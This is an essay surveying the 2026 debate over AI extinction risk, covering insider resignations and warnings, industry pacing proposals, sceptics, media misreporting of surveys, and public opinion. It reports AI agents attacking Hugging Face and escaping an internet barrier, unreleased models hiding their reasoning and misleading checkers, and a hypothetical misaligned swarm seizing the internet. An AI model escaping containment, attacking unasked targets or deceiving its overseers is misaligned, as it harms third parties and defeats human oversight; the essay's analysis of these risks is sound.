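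They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. In their view, people became powerful more through their tools than through their brains, and AI is another tool that will make people more powerful. They think some tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For instance, they don't expect AI to predict political events much better than trained people do, because chance plays too large a part in those events.

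For safety, they would therefore rely less on giving an AI the right goals and more on the methods engineers use for other machines, such as limiting a system's access, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it down. They think a business would notice that a system badly misunderstood instructions long before trusting it with anything important. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those few.

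If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a sudden leap in AI capability inside a laboratory matters much less than Yudkowsky thinks, since the rest of the world would still take years to give AI any power. But AI companies can use AI to build their next models without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt it, and this use worries pessimists most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also got past a barrier meant to keep them off the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the barrier was bad and that ordinary security work would fix it.

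The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument about intelligence, which Scott Alexander quotes and answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker thinks the pessimists treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extrapolate from animals to people and on to superintelligence. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that this process will eventually pass human level. He says he is claiming nothing more philosophically complicated.

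Alexander's reply rebuts the claim that it makes no sense to call a machine more intelligent than a person. Pinker's point about experiments needs a separate answer, because a very intelligent system might still have to wait months for a result. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends mostly on such delays.

### Warnings from inside the companies

Many of the later warnings came from people who worked at AI companies or had just left them. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI over safety in 2024, according to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It*. In January 2026, Dario Amodei published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-scale damage, as Axios reported. Others who left their companies later in 2026 included Mrinank Sharma, a head of safety at Anthropic, who warned that "the world is in peril", and Alex Turner, who left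 Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July and asked for help with a coordinated slowdown. Its signatories included co-founders of the laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September had a far greater effect than any of these. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours earlier, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

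Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes much of the thread he posted on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to build superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

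His proposals were milder than his description of the danger. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he was optimistic that American laboratories could agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He was still afraid of what the company would do as competitive pressure grew.

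Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said that current models aren't an extinction threat and that Anthropic is "trying its best", but that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA tras dimisión* (2026) reports that he said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe their competitors would misuse the technology or build it less safely.

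Newspapers soon mixed these claims up. Coxon had mentioned the end of this decade, about three years away, without giving a probability, while Hubinger's probability was for the next ten years. The Los Angeles Times wrote that researchers at Anthropic estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", which neither of them had said.

Coxon's most famous sentence is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because someone who puts the risk at 1 percent can honestly agree that AI "could" kill everyone. Most machine-learning researchers would probably agree too, since the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10 percent, though the survey question didn't include Coxon's deadline. The statement was new because the companies' own staff made it, in plain words and under their own names.

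### Christiano and Amodei

The next day, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and published his own statement, which Raj quotes in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and said the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

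Christiano gave reasons, whereas Coxon had mostly reported what people feel. He argued that AI may soon be able to do all AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion. Six months of this, he said, might produce more algorithmic progress than the field had made since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also argued that reinforcement learning can reward an agent for seeking power and hiding what it does, and that recent incidents showed this was no longer just theoretical.

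Christiano acknowledged that the timing is uncertain. OpenAI had predicted that AI could fully automate AI research within 18 months, and his own forecast ranged from several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. He didn't repeat Coxon's accusations. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety work, and that the world should judge every developer by behaviour that outsiders can verify. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, presented the statement as support for Coxon, which is a fair reading of what Christiano said about the danger.

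Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development considerably since about that summer, and because in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

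Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that he didn't want to halt training or technical progress.

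Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. He argues that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so using the extra time to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from present models about what can go wrong, and that studying them for a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

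This is a reasonable argument for a pause now, but someone could use it to postpone a pause at any time, because researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. It is persuasive only if there is reason to think that today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn from and still weak enough to be safe. Amodei evidently believes this, while pessimists such as Yudkowsky doubt that anyone can know it.

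Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan and that Musk didn't name any measures. Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

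Some people who share Amodei's worry thought he had asked for too little. Geoffrey Irving told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing was "don't speed up a lot". He thought they exaggerated how much they need each other's agreement, because a company doing something very dangerous can slow down on its own.

### The Palisade interviews

Irving was also one of the first twelve people in Palisade Research's series of filmed interviews, released at the end of September. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report, describes several of them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the laboratories were racing each other "kind of blindfolded", and that nobody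 knew whether the result would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or everybody's death. The participants also said their employers celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution.

Some laboratory staff have explained why they stay or left. According to SMARTmania, Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needs real government oversight.

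Palisade calls the sample unrepresentative and says it broadly agrees with Coxon. Ladish, the only person from Anthropic in the published series, runs Palisade. The interviews show that some well-informed people in these companies are seriously worried and willing to say so on camera. They can't show how common the worry is, and they are no evidence for Marks's claim that it increases with seniority. An anonymous survey of all technical staff at one of the companies would be much more informative.

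### After September

Coxon repeated his warning before the New York City Council on 5 October, saying that a loss of control was very likely and could end in extinction. VietTimes' *Cựu nhân viên OpenAI cảnh báo các hãng công nghệ* reports that council members also asked Morgan Dwyer, who represented OpenAI, how probable a catastrophe was. She gave no figure and said that any risk leading to catastrophe was unacceptable. Some members found this too vague. Her answer is also hard to take literally, because a company that accepted no risk couldn't release its models.

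David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one on GPT-6 Astra, resigned with a public warning, which he admitted had become "something of a cliché". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't very worried about extinction and objects mainly to OpenAI's carelessness about more ordinary dangers. Robinson's criticism is useful because readers can accept it without believing anything about superintelligence.

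In November, Christiano was more specific, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. The estimate assumes that nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), and it forecasts what AI will be able to do, so it isn't his P(doom). Christiano wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and the companies would be unable to slow down even if they saw it going wrong. He doesn't think any single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

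The same month, Axios reported warnings from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, staff said some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. Some employees wanted new training to stop. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. The staff's claims are more specific than Coxon's, but outsiders can't check them.

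In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrict their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wants a law that requires risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limits how far AI can take over its own development, and slows the most advanced work. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

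People's choices do affect the risk, as Amodei says, but careful work can make it very small only if the technical problem is solvable in time, which is what the dispute is about. Mowshowitz makes this criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complaining that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that competent people can make AI safe. Amodei's strategy is to set a good example that competitors feel obliged to copy, which he says works best for a company in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that staying in the lead also makes everyone else develop AI faster, and that this is not worth it if even the best company's precautions are far from adequate.

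### What the sceptics said in 2026

Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të* reports that the BBC spoke to current and former staff of companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind who doubted Coxon's warnings. Some responded with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated, because he gave so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

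Fraser's objection applies to someone who says that doom is certain. Hubinger says only that the chance of extinction within ten years is more than 10 percent, so he doesn't need to show that it is inevitable. The complaint about missing details is stronger, because listeners need some way to tell a well-founded fear from a vague one, even if pessimists are right that nobody can predict exactly how a cleverer opponent will win. Coxon's thread didn't give listeners much help with this.

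Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at Google DeepMind and then founded an AI safety company, explained the mockery differently. He said people in the industry had been hearing for years that AI would kill everyone. An AI researcher who laughs at such a warning may therefore just find it familiar, and doesn't necessarily think the danger is absurd.

Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of claims about AI's abilities, says Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he also calls Coxon's account of how the two companies think disconcerting and plausible. His remarks are quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. According to the same article, Marcus also observed that most of the insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields it would come from. His observation is a good reason to ask biologists how easily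 an AI could start a pandemic, but it gives less reason to doubt what researchers report about their own models, such as whether anyone knows how to control them.

The Talking Points Memo article is scornful of the probabilities. It depicts AI company staff announcing themselves as under-10-percent or over-50-percent people, as if in a late-night dormitory conversation, and questions where the figures come from. Even so, it advises left-leaning critics of AI not to dismiss the warnings as another industry trick.

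### Whether the warnings are marketing

The science writer Philip Ball makes a version of that charge in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he calls AI's destruction of humanity a story the AI industry itself has imposed. People who make this charge can mean that the companies don't believe their own warnings, that they benefit from them, or that the danger isn't real. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

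There is decent evidence that AI companies and their leaders can benefit from these warnings. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement", and he published the September one while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Cynics quoted in the Los Angeles Times think the largest companies want rules that would keep out new competitors. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* says that companies calling for more government responsibility often also want a huge expansion of data centres. Weeks before Amodei's essay, Altman and Musk had attended a meeting at which the US government urged other countries not to interfere with AI.

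Anthropic was privately circulating a draft federal law, according to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. Under the draft, the federal government could stop a company from training a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and took it to one particular court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work, then prove both again after 45 days. The draft would also prevent states from halting a dangerous model themselves. Wiblin isn't sure that a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction next year would be enough for an order. This proposal is the most awkward fact for Anthropic, because its own alignment lead puts the risk at more than 10 percent in a decade. Amodei's second essay, however, asks for much stricter law and, by Mowshowitz's account, opposes broadly overriding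 the states.

It is harder to show that the people giving the warnings are insincere. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, so he gave up money by leaving when he did. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said Hubinger's warning might complicate the company's sale of shares. The warnings also seem unlikely to be advertising, because politicians responded to them with proposals that no AI company would want. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

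Reuters reported that Anthropic also planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies selling shares list even remote risks to avoid being sued later for omitting them.

The belief is also older than the companies accused of inventing it, though they may well have spread it. People argued about superhuman AI on internet forums in the 1990s, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Several people founded or joined these companies because they already believed in the danger.

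Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind probably gave the best advice in the Palisade series when she encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Her salary is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on her word, such as whether a company accepts rules that cost it money and admits inspectors it doesn't control. Anthropic's choice of evaluators from Faculty, a firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, will be an early test. More than 100 people who work in AI signed a letter asking for evaluators "meaningfully independent" of the developers.

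### Why some warnings had more effect

| Warning | Probability given | What it asked for | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None | A six-month stop to the largest training runs | No leading laboratory stopped |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | None | Treating extinction as a global priority | Company heads signed; other researchers objected to the emphasis |
| Coxon, September 2026 | None | Agreements to slow down, perhaps a temporary ban | About 171 million views within a week; colleagues agreed in public |
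| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% within a decade | Nothing specific | Headlines worldwide, often with the wrong date |
| Christiano, September 2026 | None at first | Stronger oversight and verifiable behaviour | The press took it as support for Coxon |
| Amodei, September 2026 | None for extinction in his main argument | Evaluators and coordinated pacing, with no halt | Rivals agreed; Trump refused; critics suspected marketing |
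| Palisade interviews, September 2026 | 10% or more (Nanda), about 50% (Irving) | No common proposal | Press coverage, with doubts about the sample |

A speaker's standing mattered less than one might expect. Hinton and Bengio made the subject respectable in 2023, and nobody could say they didn't understand neural networks. But far more people read Coxon, who was almost unknown, than read Christiano, who has studied alignment for much longer and whose statement contained much more argument. Coxon had given up his job and his shares, which made him easier to trust than someone who had just joined OpenAI's board. Senior people at Anthropic probably helped him even more by confirming what he said within hours, because he would otherwise have been seen as a disgruntled former employee.

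Journalists could put Hubinger's number in a headline, and Hinton told the BBC the next day that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*. Critics could also ridicule the number. Refusing to give one has drawbacks too, as Dwyer found in New York. A figure seems to make a warning more memorable but not more convincing to people who already doubt such figures.

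The policy a speaker asks for affects who can agree. The heads of the AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk, which required nothing of them, but none of them paused after the pause letter. Amodei's plan required more than the statement but let everyone keep building. His competitors could accept that, while people who wanted a stop, such as Irving, found it weak. Agreement among executives may therefore be better evidence of how mild a proposal is than of how worried they are.

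Recent incidents probably made a large difference. Amodei had warned of "real danger" in January and Sharma had resigned from Anthropic with a dramatic message earlier in the year, so by September neither an alarmed chief executive nor a departing safety researcher was new. But in the meantime, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Both Christiano and Amodei cited recent incidents in explaining their concern, and Coxon called the attack a warning shot. Riedl could say in 2023 he had yet to see evidence he found highly credible, but by 2026 sceptics had to argue about what the evidence meant.

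We can't be sure that the incident was the cause, because AI also became much more capable over those months and Coxon was blunter than Sharma. But Amodei is a useful comparison because he was running the same company both times. In January he described the danger at length, and in September he asked his own industry to slow down.

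## How the dispute reaches the public and what it does there

Most people learn about the dispute over AI risk from headlines, which have little room for the wording of a survey question. Grace and colleagues reported that the median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 5 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A headline can easily omit that at least half of the researchers therefore answered 5 percent or more, and that the question included futures in which people survive but never regain control.

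Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that leading AI scientists see a 5 percent chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. The article presented widely varying opinions as a single finding. It also left out disempowerment, which the survey question had covered along with extinction, and added loss of control as the cause. AI Impacts had asked other respondents specifically about loss of control, and their median answer was 10 percent.

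According to The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, 48 percent of participants thought there was a 5 percent chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome. The figure actually applies only to net optimists, 48 percent of whom gave extremely bad outcomes *at least* a 5 percent chance.

IFLScience called the 5 percent a mean, but the mean was 16.2 percent. The most careful version was the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), which said that most respondents put the chance at 5 percent or more. But it made the estimate depend on AI becoming smarter than people, which the question did not. These mistakes don't all exaggerate the danger, since IFLScience made the researchers sound calmer than they were.

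Some researchers objected to the survey as well as the coverage. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the questions encouraged baseless speculation because they didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

Campaigners can drop qualifications from a warning themselves, before journalists report it. The Center for AI Safety headlined its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) with the claim that scientists had warned of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories of the Statement on AI Risk had compared AI risk with nuclear war only as a priority, and a danger's priority depends partly on what anyone can do about it.

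Portfolio summed up the 2024 round accurately in one sentence, saying that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10 percent or more. But that sentence leaves out how much they disagree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of respondents said 1 percent or less and a quarter said 25 percent or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That slightly overstates the disagreement, because about three quarters gave at least 1 percent, which is a high probability for an outcome this severe.

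Readers who ask a chatbot may not hear about the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than human experts gave. Someone who consulted several chatbots could easily mistake their similar answers for a consensus among experts.

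The same kind of thing happened to individual estimates in September 2026. The Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* explained that Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10 percent as a personal view. McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, had a second title for web browsers in which a "Senior Anthropic official admits" the danger, which makes his opinion sound like a fact the company had been hiding.

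NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* attributed the 10 percent to Geoffrey Hinton, who had only said that Hubinger's estimate didn't seem unreasonable. It then reported, as a less alarming estimate, that more than 270 experts saw a 10 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe within five years. In the Delphi study, the experts had given *each* of 18 risks a more than 10 percent chance. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent. The risks surely aren't independent, but NDTV's figure is still much lower than the experts' answers imply.

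Ball thinks arguing about the numbers misses the larger failure, which is that journalists hardly asked why people who build AI should be authorities on the end of the world. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that the news treats industry insiders as experts whether they promote AI or fear it, while putting critics in a "sceptics box". Her complaint about who gets airtime is fair, but reporters who accept it would still have to find out whether the insiders are right.

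### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Timnit Gebru and Mark Riedl had made similar objections. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of doomsday makes people care less about present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

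The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact each would have.

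The stories about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The results don't suggest that the stories also distracted people from present harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and did not clearly change in the third.

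One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests (P = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi then ran the third experiment with 4,800 people, partly to check their earlier results. This time the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. These figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any real fall was probably small.

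The title of their paper is firmer than the text, where they say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The university's headline is based on a different finding, that participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of both about equally.

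The experiments tested one brief exposure and let people rate every danger highly. Riedl's objection, though, was about limited money and attention, and a parliament with time for only one AI law has to prioritise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the result counts against the simple claim that individuals get distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

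*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out what would have to be true for talk of extinction to distract institutions from present harms. One version of the argument is that such talk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and even if the talk did bring in money, someone would need to show that the money made present harms harder to deal with. Another version is about technology executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves. The paper accepts that these executives could well distract from present harms, but asks whether talk of extinction made them prominent. Researchers could look for evidence in grant budgets and parliamentary records from before and after the 2023 warnings.

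### What the public thinks

In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo News, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control.

Far fewer than half of the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey would presumably have given YouGov the same answer as the 53 percent. A similar share of them, 51 percent, gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 10 percent or more, but most people wouldn't call something with a 10 percent chance likely. Only 26 percent of the researchers put the chance at 25 percent or more.

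The public is also much gloomier than experts about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults, as Portfolio reports. Expectations of faster progress don't explain the gap, because the public predicted less progress than experts did on 71 percent of the questions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting study. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10 percent. Researchers who expect powerful AI soon often worry about it, but ordinary people seem to have other reasons for their pessimism, perhaps including their jobs.

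Newer polls show broad support for restraint. In the October 2026 poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. NDTV also cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83 percent wanted to regulate AI or slow it down, and 65 percent thought American companies should pace themselves even if China didn't agree to. But the 83 percent may want different policies, since regulating or slowing AI could mean anything from labels on fake videos to a ban on superintelligence.

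None of this shows that people rank the danger among their top concerns. In a poll, the interviewer has already chosen the subject, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing. Suppose 80 percent of voters call the control of AI very important and 90 percent say the same of the cost of living. A campaigner could truthfully claim overwhelming public support for controlling AI, yet all of those voters might choose a candidate because of food prices. To measure priority, a pollster has to ask what the most important problem is without suggesting answers, or ask what people would give up to reduce the risk.

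SmarterArticles describes people who read that AI might kill everyone and then, perhaps within the hour, ask a chatbot to draft an email. In the YouGov survey, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This behaviour isn't necessarily inconsistent, because one person giving up chatbots does practically nothing to prevent extinction. We therefore can't tell how frightened people are from whether they use AI.

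### Officials declare the warnings wrong

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people had expected to be a big step towards AGI. It got record scores on some tests, but many users found it worse in everyday use. Bugs and the sudden withdrawal of older models also annoyed them. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong".

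Krishnan's claim was about timing, and it had some merit. MIT Technology Review interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and published the results that December. Most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reproduces the start of the article. But a single disappointing product can't prove that AGI is far off. Sacks's statement was broader, but GPT-5's poor reception had almost no bearing on whether anyone could control a much more capable system.

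The interviewees remained worried. Stuart Russell said that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought that even a thirty-year timeline would justify having many people work on the problem. She noted that typical forecasts had shrunk from many decades to between a few years and twenty. Daniel Kokotajlo called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

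Russell's reply holds for his own argument but not for everyone's. Kokotajlo's scenario was about the next few years, and people who think alignment mainly needs more time should become more hopeful when they get it. Jeffrey Ladish did, saying "Thank God we have more time". Someone who cites short timelines when AI is advancing quickly, but calls them irrelevant when it slows down, gives critics no way to use the slowdown as evidence against the warning.

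A year later, politicians sounded different. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and that the company had announced it would hold back its latest model for safety reasons. Shapira lists some of the political changes in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Trump met the heads of AI companies, who promised to police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers. Greg Brockman of OpenAI withdrew a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, an AI political fund, and the Daily Beast reported a rift over AI policy between Sacks and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff.

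Shapira belongs to PauseAI and so has reason to welcome signs of a shift. Trump had still rejected a slowdown, and a promise by companies to police themselves isn't a law. The Hugging Face break-in was evidence of how AI agents behave when their safeguards fail, but neither the alarm over it nor the disappointment over GPT-5 settled how hard alignment is.

### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Podcasters and debating societies offered to host it before Pinker had replied. Pinker declined in an open letter in the magazine Quillette, calling such debates a spectator sport. Alexander responded with his own letter.

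Pinker also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity, and argued that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. His example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of his letter, reports that he conceded he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected companies to release them so recklessly. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it.

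Alexander answered the point about intelligence partly by citing Pinker's record. He said Pinker had doubted since 2019 that language models would get much more intelligent. He also said that in 2022 Pinker doubted larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and that the next model could do that sum. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument for expecting it to do so just below human ability.

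He also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on a wide range of tests. If that is right, models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most others, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He compared Pinker's objection to a joke paper arguing that machines can never be larger than humans because "large" could mean tall, heavy or wide, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

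This is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to stop improving, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent system would want power. Alexander needs a separate argument for that, such as instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on a desire to dominate.

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander, who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent, wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow down. Both could support independent inspectors at AI companies. They could usefully have argued about whether agents that escape their constraints might become an extinction risk, and whether preventing this requires a slowdown.

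Much of the hostility was about conduct. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted, with qualified approval, Pinker's accusation that people worried about AI had a "bad epistemic habit" of stacking one dubious assumption on another. According to Alexander, Pinker apologised in 2026 for any unintended offence in his social media posts but denied having made personal attacks. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. He agreed with Pinker that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and admitted that this hadn't been his purpose. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watch him squirm.

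Pinker's old predictions are fair evidence of how well he has judged AI. Whether he behaved honourably has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it is more entertaining, and readers interested mainly in the quarrel may miss that he changed his mind about language models.

### "Doomer" and other labels

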